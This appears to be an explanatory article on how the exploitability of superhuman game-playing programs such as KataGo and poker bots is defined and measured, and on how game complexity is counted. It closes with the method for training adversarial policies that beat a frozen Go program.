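# How the exploitability of superhuman game-playing agents depends on game complexity

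## What does it mean for a superhuman player to be exploitable, and what makes a game complex?

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, loses most of its games to an opponent that ordinary amateurs can beat. The opponent is another program, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained only to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. They capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board.

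A player that does well against a broad field of opponents can still do badly against the one best suited to beat it. Game theorists call the player's shortfall against that worst-case opponent its exploitability, and they define it exactly. Larger games may leave more room for hidden weaknesses, and games range in size from toy poker, with under a thousand decision points, to Go, which has more positions than the observable universe has atoms. Complexity is harder to define than exploitability because there are several measures of it, and they don't agree.

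### Worst-case loss

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. A strategy, called a "policy" in reinforcement learning, gives the probability of each legal move in every situation a player could face. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player has an ordinary optimisation problem. The solution is the best response, the strategy that scores highest on average against that fixed opponent.

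A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Finite two-player zero-sum games always have at least one, and all their equilibria give the same average payoff, called the value of the game. Write v(π₁, π₂) for the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. The value v* is then

v* = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of v(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of v(π₁, π₂).

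A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets, on average, at least the game's value for its side, v*, against any opponent. Any other strategy π may get less, and its exploitability is the gap v* − v(π, b(π)), where b(π) is the best response to π. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) uses the standard method for a pair of strategies, which adds the two players' gaps to get a total called NashConv and halves it to get the pair's exploitability. The game's value cancels in the sum because one player's value is minus the other's. This helps because nobody knows the value of chess or full-size Go.

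Rock-paper-scissors illustrates how exploitability is calculated. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the value of the game is 0. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. Always playing rock would break even against this player, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1 per round. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each move one third of the time has exploitability 0. A player who always chooses rock has exploitability 1, the maximum, because an opponent can win every round by playing paper.

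The 40/30/30 player also shows why a good record can mislead. If its opponents all play only rock or only scissors, it breaks even against those who play rock and profits from those who play scissors, so its weakness doesn't show until it faces someone who plays paper.

In Go and chess, unlike rock-paper-scissors, both players see everything, so some perfect strategy exists that never needs to randomise. These games also end only in a win, a loss or (in chess) a draw, which makes exact exploitability a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat is maximally exploitable, just like a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard the winning line is to find, for instance by how much training an opponent needs to learn it. Estimating a best response that nobody can compute is a separate problem.

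It is therefore unsurprising that a winning strategy against KataGo exists. As Wang and colleagues note, perfect play in Go is computationally infeasible, so the program must have weaknesses. We still need to explain how an opponent that plays Go badly could find one.

### How programs become superhuman, and what the word covers

Most of the board-game programs discussed here learn like AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018. A neural network takes in a position. Its policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning. Neither output is fully reliable alone, so the program also looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search.

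The search starts at the current position and walks down the tree of possible continuations. At each step it favours moves that the policy head rates highly, that have scored well so far, or that it has seldom tried. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds that position, scores it with the value head, and uses the score to update the running average of every position along the path. Each walk is called a visit. After a set number of visits, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option. More visits generally make the program play better, and an operator can change the number, or switch the search off, without retraining.

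The program trains through self-play, playing both sides of a very large number of games. It then adjusts the policy head to imitate the moves the search preferred, and the value head to predict who won. Because the search looks further ahead than the network alone, imitating it should make the network a bit better, which in turn improves the next round of searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo's strongest network at the time of the attack took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip.

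"Superhuman" describes how such a program performs against people. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their agent for the online strategy game Generals.io beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in every weekly standing for two months. That is superhuman play in the ordinary sense, but the agent still lost about a quarter of its games to one player and over a third to the other. The label summarises average results against opponents who were trying to play well, so it doesn't limit how often an opponent that specialises in beating the agent could win.

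Sometimes the evidence that a program is superhuman is even more indirect. Part of the evidence for KataGo is that it beat another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. KataGo is surely superhuman, as there is plenty of other evidence, but this inference assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which the attack on KataGo shows is not always true.

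### Self-play in theory and in practice

There is good reason to expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because a program that plays itself trains against an opponent adapted to its habits. If a habit loses games, training should make the program less likely to repeat it.

Idealised versions of this argument have been proved. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones. If the first strategy in rock-paper-scissors is rock, the best response is paper. Paper is also the best response to an even mix of rock and paper, but after it is added a second time, scissors does at least as well. The individual choices keep changing, but their running average approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) states the general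 result that the exploitability of the average falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

If training skips the averaging and each new strategy only has to beat the latest one, the strategies cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Each strategy beats its predecessor, so training appears to make steady progress, but every one of them is maximally exploitable. Rudolph and colleagues note that learning methods that make small adjustments instead of switching completely can also cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. Some methods can't represent a randomised strategy at all.

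Keeping the average does not fully solve the problem. Each round of fictitious play requires a best response, which in a large game means solving a reinforcement-learning problem, and convergence may take a great many rounds. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs, on five games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. Methods adapted from procedures with convergence proofs did not outperform generic ones that adjust the policy a little at a time while keeping it fairly random. So we can infer rather little about the neural-network version of a procedure from whether the ideal version has a theoretical guarantee.

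The cycling argument is weaker in Go, since perfect play there needs no randomising. But in any large game, practical self-play only teaches the program about positions that come up. Both sides share the same network and the same misjudgements, so if neither steers towards a certain kind of position, no training game will expose a misjudgement there. Wang and colleagues observe that self-play will tend to have already turned up the exploits that are easy to discover, leaving the program immune to them. The remaining exploits should be hard to find, though how hard is an empirical question.

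A game is non-transitive when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, which would confine these cycles mostly to weak players. The KataGo result is evidence against a strong reading of that claim, because the trained adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues treat this cycle as a sign of a genuine attack. An opponent that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not have revealed a specific flaw.

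### Measures of complexity

The most familiar measure is state-space size, the number of legal positions that play can reach from the start. Noughts and crosses has 5,478. Game-tree size instead counts possible courses of play, so it counts a position once for each move order that leads to it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 complete games. For large games, people usually estimate game-tree size as bᵈ, where b is the branching factor (the average number of legal moves per turn) and d is the number of moves in a typical game. Othello has about 10 choices per move and lasts about 58 moves, which gives 10⁵⁸.

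Games with hidden information need another count, the number of information sets. An information set contains all the situations that a player can't tell apart. In poker, for example, a player can't see the opponent's cards, so many different deals look identical to that player. A strategy must use the same move probabilities in every situation in an information set.

Leduc poker, a toy game that researchers use for testing, has few enough information sets to count by hand. The deck has six cards, two each of three ranks. Each player gets one private card and the players bet, then one shared card comes face up and they bet again, with at most two raises per round. Each betting round has six decision points and can end in five ways without a fold. The opening round therefore has 6 private cards × 6 decision points = 36 information sets. The second round has 6 × 5 card combinations × 5 earlier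 betting sequences × 6 decision points = 900, for a total of 936. A spectator who could see both hands would count 3,780 situations.

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, does the same for two-player Texas hold'em. In the limit version, which fixes the size of bets, the spectator's count is about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ and the players' count about 3.19 × 10¹⁴. The ratio is 990, the number of two-card hands the opponent could hold once a player has seen seven cards. The number of information sets matters because the convergence bound of counterfactual regret minimization, the standard algorithm for approximating equilibria in poker, grows in proportion to it.

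Another way to measure a game's complexity is by how hard perfect play is to compute. Complexity theorists study this for boards of arbitrary size. Go with the basic ko rule (which forbids immediately undoing a capture) is EXPTIME-complete, as *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) recounts, so in the worst case the time needed to decide who wins a position must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Othello is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with a modest amount of memory, and most theorists expect those to need exponential time too. These classes describe how difficulty grows with board size. They don't measure the difficulty of one particular board, which is a finite problem that a big enough look-up table would solve.

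For a particular board, the practical test is whether anyone has solved the game. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, distinguishes three levels. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the start, weakly solved if we also have a usable strategy that achieves it, and strongly solved if we know the result from every position that can arise. Takizawa weakly solved Othello, showing that perfect play is a draw. The accompanying program never loses from the opening position, so its exploitability is zero. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a complete table of results for Connect Four in 47 hours on one processor core. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes and confirms that the first player wins by starting in the centre.

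Go is much further from being solved. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) proves values for boards of up to 30 points, such as 5×6, under the rule that no earlier whole-board position may recur. It extrapolates that 6×6, which remains unsolved, would take about 50 days or more on a 192-thread machine. Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta essentially solved limit hold'em poker in 2015, with a strategy whose worst-case loss is too small to notice in a lifetime of play, but no-limit hold'em remains unsolved.

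In the table, figures marked "exact" are true counts, and the others are estimates that could be off by several powers of ten. The game-tree column gives the spectator's count of decision situations for the poker games and the estimated number of courses of play for the board games.

| Game | Positions | Game tree | Information sets | Solved, late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | – | 3,780 (exact) | 936 (exact) | Yes, numerically |
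| Connect Four, 7×6 | 4.5 × 10¹² (exact) | 10²¹ | nothing hidden | Strongly; first player wins |
| Othello, 8×8 | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | nothing hidden | Weakly; draw |
| Chess | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹²³ | nothing hidden | No |
| Limit hold'em, two players | – | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ (exact) | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ (exact) | Essentially |
| No-limit hold'em, two players, $20,000 stacks | – | 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ (exact) | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ (exact) | No |
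| Go, 5×5 | 4.1 × 10¹¹ (exact) | – | nothing hidden | Weakly; Black takes the whole board |
| Go, 6×6 | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ (exact) | – | nothing hidden | No |
| Go, 7×7 | 8.4 × 10²² (exact) | – | nothing hidden | No |
| Go, 9×9 | 1.0 × 10³⁸ (exact) | – | nothing hidden | No |
| Go, 13×13 | 3.7 × 10⁷⁹ (exact) | – | nothing hidden | No |
| Go, 19×19 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ (exact) | 10³⁶⁰ | nothing hidden | No |
| Stratego | 10¹¹⁵ | 10⁵³⁵ | no count found | No |

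Published comparisons often mix these columns. Wang and colleagues give Go approximately 10¹⁷² possible states. That figure matches 3³⁶¹, the number of ways to mark each of 361 points as empty, black or white, but only about 1.2% of those arrangements are legal. Tromp and Farnebäck's exact count of legal positions is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰. Timbers and colleagues list 10¹⁴ "decision points" for limit hold'em, 10¹⁶⁰ for no-limit and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, but the poker numbers count information sets, which include the full betting history, while the Go number counts positions, which leave out the history. Go's number would be far larger if it were counted the same way as poker's.

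Papers also use different measures of complexity for Stratego, a war game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from DeepMind, estimates that the game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same figure as the number of "game states". *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) uses the number of possible piece configurations, over 10³³, to gauge how much information is hidden.

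### Where the measures disagree

Ranking games by number of positions gives a different order from ranking them by the size of their game trees. Stratego has fewer positions than Go but a larger game tree. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions and chess about 10⁴⁴, but backgammon's estimated game tree is larger (10¹⁴⁴ against 10¹²³) because the dice multiply the options at every turn. A 2×2 Go board has only 57 legal positions, but Tromp and Farnebäck report 386,356,909,593 possible games on it.

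Tree estimates are also sensitive to their inputs. DeepMind's statement that Stratego's tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's implies a Go tree of 10³⁶⁰, which matches 250 choices per move over 150 moves. With 211 moves, a common figure for the average professional game, Go's tree grows to about 10⁵⁰⁶, and the gap shrinks from 175 orders of magnitude to about 29.

A game's size also doesn't predict how hard it is to solve. Gomoku, or five in a row, has around 10¹⁰⁵ positions on a 15×15 board, far more than chess, yet it has been solved. Othello was solved before 6×6 Go, although it has over a hundred billion times as many positions. This is partly because of Go's repetition rule. If no earlier position may recur, whether a move is legal depends on the whole history of the game, so two identical boards can have different winners. Kharma and Schintke found that with perfect play on the 4×7 board,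 Black captures everything and wins by 28 points under the older rule set that solvers used, but wins by only 12 under the stricter repetition rule. The number of legal positions is the same under both.

No-limit poker shows that a game can gain a huge number of states without gaining many meaningful choices. In 2009 the no-limit event of the Annual Computer Poker Competition used blinds (forced opening bets) of $1 and $2 and gave each player a $400 stack. In 2010 the blinds became $50 and $100 and the stacks $20,000, so each player still started with 200 big blinds. But players could now bet any whole number of dollars up to 20,000, and by Johanson's count the game grew from about 1.4 × 10⁵¹ states to 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴. Almost all of that growth comes from distinctions like the one between a $99 bet and a $101 bet, which Johanson expects to matter very little in practice. If exploitability depended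 only on the number of states, players should have been far more exploitable in the 2010 game.

Comparing Go across board sizes avoids most of these disagreements. As the board grows, the number of possible positions, the choices per move and the typical game length all increase while the rules stay the same. "More complex" therefore has a fairly clear meaning within this family of games, though not between Go and poker.

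## How is exploitability measured in games of different size?

In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response to a player in a fraction of a second. In limit hold'em, the same computation takes a cluster of processors about a day, and in no-limit hold'em, chess and full-size Go it is infeasible. For those games, researchers build or train an opponent that only approximates the best response, so its results support weaker conclusions about the player.

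### Exact calculation

The exact method works backwards through the whole game tree from the ends, where the payoffs are known. At the best responder's turns, it chooses the move with the highest value. At the fixed player's turns and at chance events such as card deals, it averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The resulting value at the start of the game is the value of the best response.

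Hidden information complicates the calculation, because the best responder must choose the same move in all situations it can't tell apart. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual solution. The algorithm carries a list of "reach probabilities" down the game tree, one for each hand the fixed player might hold. Each is the probability that the player would be dealt that hand and then make the moves that lead to the current point in the tree.

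Suppose the fixed player holds an ace or a queen with equal probability, always bets the ace, and bluffs with the queen a quarter of the time. The best responder holds a king, the pot is 2 chips and the bet is 1. After a bet, the reach probabilities are 0.5 for the ace and 0.125 for the queen. Calling gains 3 chips against the queen and loses 1 against the ace, so it is worth 0.125 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.125 chips per deal. Folding is worth 0, so the best response folds. If the fixed player bluffed with the queen half the time, calling would be worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, and the best response would call.

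A complete player needs a strategy for each seat: π₁ for the first and π₂ for the second. With v as the first player's average payoff, the shortfall in the first seat is v* − v(π₁, b(π₁)). The game is worth −v* to the second player, so the shortfall in the second seat is v(b(π₂), π₂) − v*. Adding the two removes v*:

NashConv(π) = v(b(π₂), π₂) − v(π₁, b(π₁)).

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) also uses this form to evaluate its learning method. This form needs only the results of two best responses, one against each seat.

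Dark Hex, a connection game in which players can't see each other's moves, shows how the formula works in an unfair game. Rudolph and colleagues calculated that the 3×3 version has a value of 1, so a perfect first player always wins. A perfect second player therefore loses every game to a best response, even though it has no weakness. If a program's worst-case average is 0.8 in the first seat and −1 in the second, its NashConv is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, all of it from the first seat, and its exploitability is half that, 0.1.

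Exploitability can be calculated exactly even in some games with billions of states. Rudolph and colleagues released code that does this in roughly 30 to 90 seconds per player for five games with between 6 million and 27 million information sets and up to 29 billion states. Limit hold'em is much bigger, with nearly 10¹⁸ states by Johanson and colleagues' count, which would take ten years to visit at three billion a second.

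They got around this by using the structure of poker. Their algorithm goes through the game states as a spectator who can't see the private cards would see them, and handles all of a player's possible hands (up to 1,326) together. It can then look up the fixed player's strategy once for all of them, which they estimate made the calculation about 110 times faster. At the end of a round, only the ranking of the two hands matters, so the algorithm sorts hands by strength instead of comparing every pair, which makes it another 7.7 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as the same makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining calculation splits into 24,570 separate parts that take about four and a half minutes each, or 76 processor-days in total, so 72 processors can finish it in just over a day.

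### Local best response

Even with shortcuts, exploitability can't be computed exactly for no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, an approximation that takes little computation. It plays many ordinary hands against the program, choosing each move as it comes up instead of working out a full counter-strategy, and its average winnings are the estimate of the program's exploitability.

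Before each decision, the method updates the probability of each hand the program could hold. It starts by assigning equal probability to every hand that doesn't conflict with its own cards. Whenever the program acts, the method looks up how often the program would take that action with each possible hand, multiplies the old probabilities by these frequencies, and rescales them to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the resulting probabilities are exact because the method can query the program's real strategy.

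It then values a short list of moves by looking one action ahead. The program may fold in reply, but if it doesn't, the method assumes that both sides will check or call until the end. Let P be the pot, k the amount needed to call, and w the chance of winning at showdown. For a bet of a chips, let f be the chance that the program folds, and w′ the chance of winning against the hands that stay in. Then

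value of calling = wP − (1 − w)k

value of betting = fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(k + a)].

For example, suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and the chance of winning is 40%. Checking is worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold half the time, and the chance of winning against the remaining hands is 30%, betting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5, so the method bets. When no move is worth more than 0, it folds.

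The assumption that betting stops makes local best response fast but greedy. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a player that always calls, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The best response to this player waits for the last card, then bets everything whenever it has the better chance of winning, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. When Lisý and Bowling allowed local best response only to fold or call, it won nothing. With larger bets available in all four rounds, it won 34 big blinds per hand, because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50% instead of waiting for the last card. When they made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

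So the estimate depends heavily on choices unrelated to the player being tested. In one case it was useless. Lisý and Bowling built a program that kept full information about the cards but considered only four moves: fold, call, bet the pot, or go all-in. An exact best response limited to the same four moves could win 90 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand) against it, but local best response lost 536 mbb/h. When local best response was allowed many more bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/h.

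The method is still in use because it takes little computation. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) reports about 12 processor-hours for each saved version of a poker program. But the rule that betting stops is specific to poker, and it isn't obvious what should replace it in other games.

### Learning a best response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-made rule with a trained neural network. Because the victim's strategy is fixed, its moves are just part of the environment, like dice rolls, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train an exploiter to approximate the best response. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, trains much as AlphaZero does, with a version of Monte Carlo tree search adapted to hidden information. To choose a move, it does the following:

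1. It works out how likely each hidden situation is, given everything the exploiter has seen and how the victim would have played in each case. It then draws one situation at random.
2. It walks down the search tree from there. On the exploiter's turns it chooses moves as AlphaZero does. On the victim's turns it follows the victim's own policy.
3. If the walk reaches the end of the game, it takes the real result. If it reaches a situation that isn't yet in the tree, the exploiter's network estimates the result.
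4. It updates the running averages along the path. These averages belong to information sets rather than to the hidden situation it drew, so the exploiter can't learn to act on cards it wouldn't see.
5. After a set number of walks, it picks a move from the visit counts in the usual way.

The first step is the main difference from earlier search methods of this kind, which ignored the victim's behaviour when drawing hidden situations and therefore don't converge to the exact best response however long they run. It is also the main limitation, because the list of hidden situations has to fit in memory. That is easy for the two private cards of hold'em but not for Stratego, which has more than 10³³ possible piece configurations. Go has no hidden information, so the first step is unnecessary and the method becomes ordinary tree search with the victim's policy supplying the replies. If the victim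 is too slow to query thousands of times per move, an approximate copy can replace it during the search. The resulting exploiter will be weaker, but its winnings against the real victim are still evidence that the victim is exploitable.

Timbers and colleagues checked the method on players whose exact exploitability they could calculate or look up. Against a player that moves at random, it recovered 98% of the exact value in Leduc poker, 95% to 97% in three sizes of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and 96% to 99% on four small maps of Scotland Yard, a pursuit board game. Random players are easy to exploit, so they also tested rough approximations of an equilibrium, which they made by stopping a standard solver after ten iterations. Against these, the method recovered 94.9% to 99.9%, depending on the version of Goofspiel or Scotland Yard.

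Limit hold'em was the largest game in which they could compare all three approaches. The figures are NashConv in mbb/h:

| Player under test | Exact | Local best response | ISMCTS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,310 | 2,270 |
| Moves at random | 8,800 | 5,690 | 7,960 |

Against random play, the learned method found 90% of the exact value and local best response found 65%. Against the player that always calls, local best response found slightly more than the learned method, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is correct for that opponent.

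These results are encouraging, but they come from small games or very simple players. The learned method's estimates also vary between implementations. An earlier version of the paper by Timbers and colleagues gives 1,610 mbb/h for the player that always calls and 8,710 for the random one. The exact values hadn't changed, so the later exploiter was much better against one player and somewhat worse against the other. Where exact exploitability can't be calculated, a reader would see only two different estimates for the same player.

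The method is also slow. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation (30 microseconds), so it makes sense only where the exact calculation isn't possible.

### Weak attackers and robust players

Every approximate figure here is a lower bound on exploitability. The exploiter makes legal moves and sees only what a player in its position can see, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a best response, apart from sampling error. A high figure therefore shows that the player is exploitable, but a low one may mean either that the player is robust or that the exploiter is weak.

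*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, against a trained exploiter. In a small three-player version of the game, the exploiter won less against more advanced versions of Solly, with its winnings falling to about 0.25 units per round. Those versions may have been harder to exploit, or this exploiter may have been unable to learn their weaknesses, so the paper treats the exploiter's winnings as a lower bound on Solly's exploitability.

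Timbers and colleagues found a clearer case of attacker failure in chess. In their early experiments, the exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style chess program trained for 50,000 steps, but not the same program trained for 100,000 or more. They think the exploiter never won a first game by chance against the longer-trained versions, so it had nothing to learn from. If so, its failure is little evidence that the chess program had no losing lines.

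A strong general player can also win far less from a flawed agent than a dedicated exploiter would. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc player with a basic self-play method. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of random play, yet a near-perfect player won only 0.72 chips per hand from it, about 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy protects against losing but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

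### Measures for chess and Go

In games without hidden information, even an exact calculation of exploitability would provide little information. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a Go program that always plays the same move in the same position has an exploitability of either 0 or 1. The usual half-point in the scoring rules out draws, so perfect play wins for one colour. With the losing colour, the program can't do worse than the game's value. With the winning colour, it either beats every opponent, a gap of 0, or loses to at least one, a gap of 2. Exploitability is half the total gap across both colours, so a single losing line with the winning colour counts as badly as always resigning. If perfect play in chess is a draw, as most experts believe, chess adds just one intermediate value, one half.

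The same problem can arise in poker, where exploitability normally has a finer scale. Timbers and colleagues compared two Leduc players with almost identical exact scores. One used the strategy an equilibrium solver had reached after seven rounds (exploitability 1.01), and the other always folds (exactly 1). The exploiter took noticeably longer to learn to beat the solver's strategy, a difference that appears in the training curve but not in the final score. An exploiter only has to bet to beat a player that always folds, whereas the solver's mistakes depend on the cards and the betting.

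For Go, the simplest alternative is the adversary's win rate against a victim with a stated number of visits. If the players alternate colours and there are no draws, a win rate of w gives an average payoff of 2w − 1, which is a lower bound on exploitability. A win rate of 95% gives a bound of 0.9, while 40% gives −0.2, which is not a useful bound because exploitability can't be negative. But winning 40% of games against a superhuman program is still strong evidence of a flaw if the adversary otherwise plays like a beginner, so the win rate needs to be read together with the adversary's general strength.

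*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes two compute-based measures. The first, training-compute robustness, is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the victim in at least a fraction 1 − p of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. When p is 10%, the adversary must win at least 90% of games. The measure also depends on the attacker's access to the victim. In this paper the attacker has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but can't copy its weights.

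No one can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments only give an upper bound on this kind of robustness. If an adversary reaches a 90% win rate after 2,000 GPU-days, the true figure at the 10% level is 2,000 GPU-days or less. At the 50% level, the compute needed can't exceed what it takes to train the victim from scratch, because a copy of the victim wins half its games against the original. An attacker who could copy the weights would need no training at all.

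Tseng and colleagues often express the compute used to train an adversary as a percentage of the compute used to train its victim. That makes results easier to compare, but the percentage is higher when the victim was trained with little compute. They trained one victim for 563 GPU-days, which is relatively little, and the adversary that beat it is listed at 467% of that. Most of the adversary's total came from an older adversary it started from, which had already been trained for 2,223 GPU-days against a different program. The additional training took less compute than the victim's, so the 467% figure doesn't show that this victim is unusually robust.

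Tseng and colleagues' second measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly the victim's win rate against the adversary rises as the victim gets more computation per move. The flaw is shallow if a little extra search is enough to defeat the attack, but if the victim keeps losing with a hundred times as many visits, its search isn't correcting the underlying misjudgement. As a baseline, they let the victim play a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. Extra search should help at least that much against an opponent that plays badly, so a much slower improvement against an adversary is a sign of weakness. This measure also depends on which adversaries are tested, since extra search might help less against a new one than against any earlier one.

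### Comparing scores across games

Differences in units also make exploitability hard to compare. Johanson and colleagues give the exploitability of always calling in limit hold'em as 1,163 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the table above gives 2,330. Both figures are right, because the second is NashConv, which adds the values for the two seats instead of averaging them. For other units there is no agreed conversion, such as between chips lost at poker and games lost at Go.

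*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports the exact exploitability of computer-written search programs in several small games. The lowest scores were 0.91 in Leduc poker and 0.47 in Liar's Dice, so the Leduc player looks about twice as exploitable. But random play is also more exploitable in Leduc, at 2.37 compared with 0.78 in Liar's Dice, according to figures from Timbers and colleagues. Assuming both groups used the same standard rules, the Leduc player is 38% as exploitable as random play and the Liar's Dice player 61%, which reverses the order. Random play is an arbitrary baseline that loses more in some games than in others, so neither ranking is the correct one.

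Li and colleagues compare algorithms over hundreds of games without averaging raw scores. During development, they divide each improvement by the room left for improvement, and in the final evaluation they rank the algorithms within each game and combine the rankings. This works for choosing the best algorithm, but it doesn't show whether players of one game are more exploitable than players of another. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) divides an exploiter's winnings by those of the exact best response, which gives a unitless score between 0 and 1. This is a good way to grade exploiters, but nobody has the exact best response's winnings for large games.

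Draws distort comparisons of win rates between games. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter soon won almost every game of Go and Connect Four against random play, but in chess it still drew about 10% of the time. If an adversary wins less often in chess than in Go, part of the reason may be that chess games easily end in draws.

Scores are also hard to compare near either end of the scale. Two adversaries that each win 99% of their games may differ greatly in strength, and the difference appears only when the victim searches more. Near zero, small absolute errors become large percentages, as Timbers and colleagues found when they ran the equilibrium solver longer. Small and large games may also test different abilities. Rudolph and colleagues point out that success in a game like Leduc requires getting the probabilities almost exactly right in a few situations that come up constantly, whereas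 a player of a large game must handle situations it has never seen.

The most serious obstacle to comparing games of different sizes is that the attacker's effort varies. In the smallest games, the attacker is perfect. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* used somewhat larger games, where training a player took under four hours and estimating its exploitability took up to twelve, so the attacker could get more computing time than the victim. The adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against recent KataGo networks used between 6% and 13% as much compute as their victims. If the bounds on exploitability become looser as games grow, agents for large games will look less exploitable than they are. A fair experiment would hold the attacker's effort constant, but that could mean using the same number of GPU-days on every board or the same share of the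 victim's training compute. When victims for larger boards take more compute to train, these two rules give the attacker different amounts of compute and could lead to different results.

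## How is an adversary trained against a superhuman player?

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo by modifying the self-play method that produced KataGo. The adversary learns from games against KataGo instead of against itself, and when it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies. In principle, the same changes would work for any game that an AlphaZero-style program can learn.

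### What the attacker can do

The adversary plays one side of an ordinary game, making only legal moves, and can't tamper with what the victim sees. The victim's weights are frozen, so it doesn't learn from its losses, even if the adversary plays it a million times. Anyone who attacks a released program with fixed weights is in the same situation.

The attacker also has gray-box access, so it can query the victim's network but can't see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. These conditions are the same for any board size, but larger games usually involve bigger networks and more moves, so each training game takes more compute.

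### Learning only from the adversary's side

The adversary starts with random weights, so it plays more or less at random at first. Copying the victim's weights would break the gray-box rule, and Wang and colleagues also expected a random start to make the adversary more likely to explore for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of the time, and they measured that it needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

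The adversary then plays many games against the frozen victim, KataGo, in a procedure called victim-play. Training works as it does in self-play, where a program plays both sides and learns from the moves of both, except that the adversary learns only from its own turns. Learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

### Looking ahead with the victim's network

Ordinary tree search uses the searching program's own network to predict the opponent's moves. This works in self-play, where both players use the same network, but an adversary early in its training would predict KataGo's replies badly. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to use the victim's network for the victim's moves, as Timbers and colleagues' method does. They call the result Adversarial MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search).

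At the adversary's turns, the search chooses the move c with the highest score, as usual:

score(c) = V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average value found so far after move c, and p(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy head gives to that move. n(c) is the number of positions counted so far below the move, N is the number counted in the whole tree, and α sets how much the search explores. The counts and averages leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there, so the values come from the adversary's network. At the victim's turns, the simplest version samples a move from the victim's policy head.

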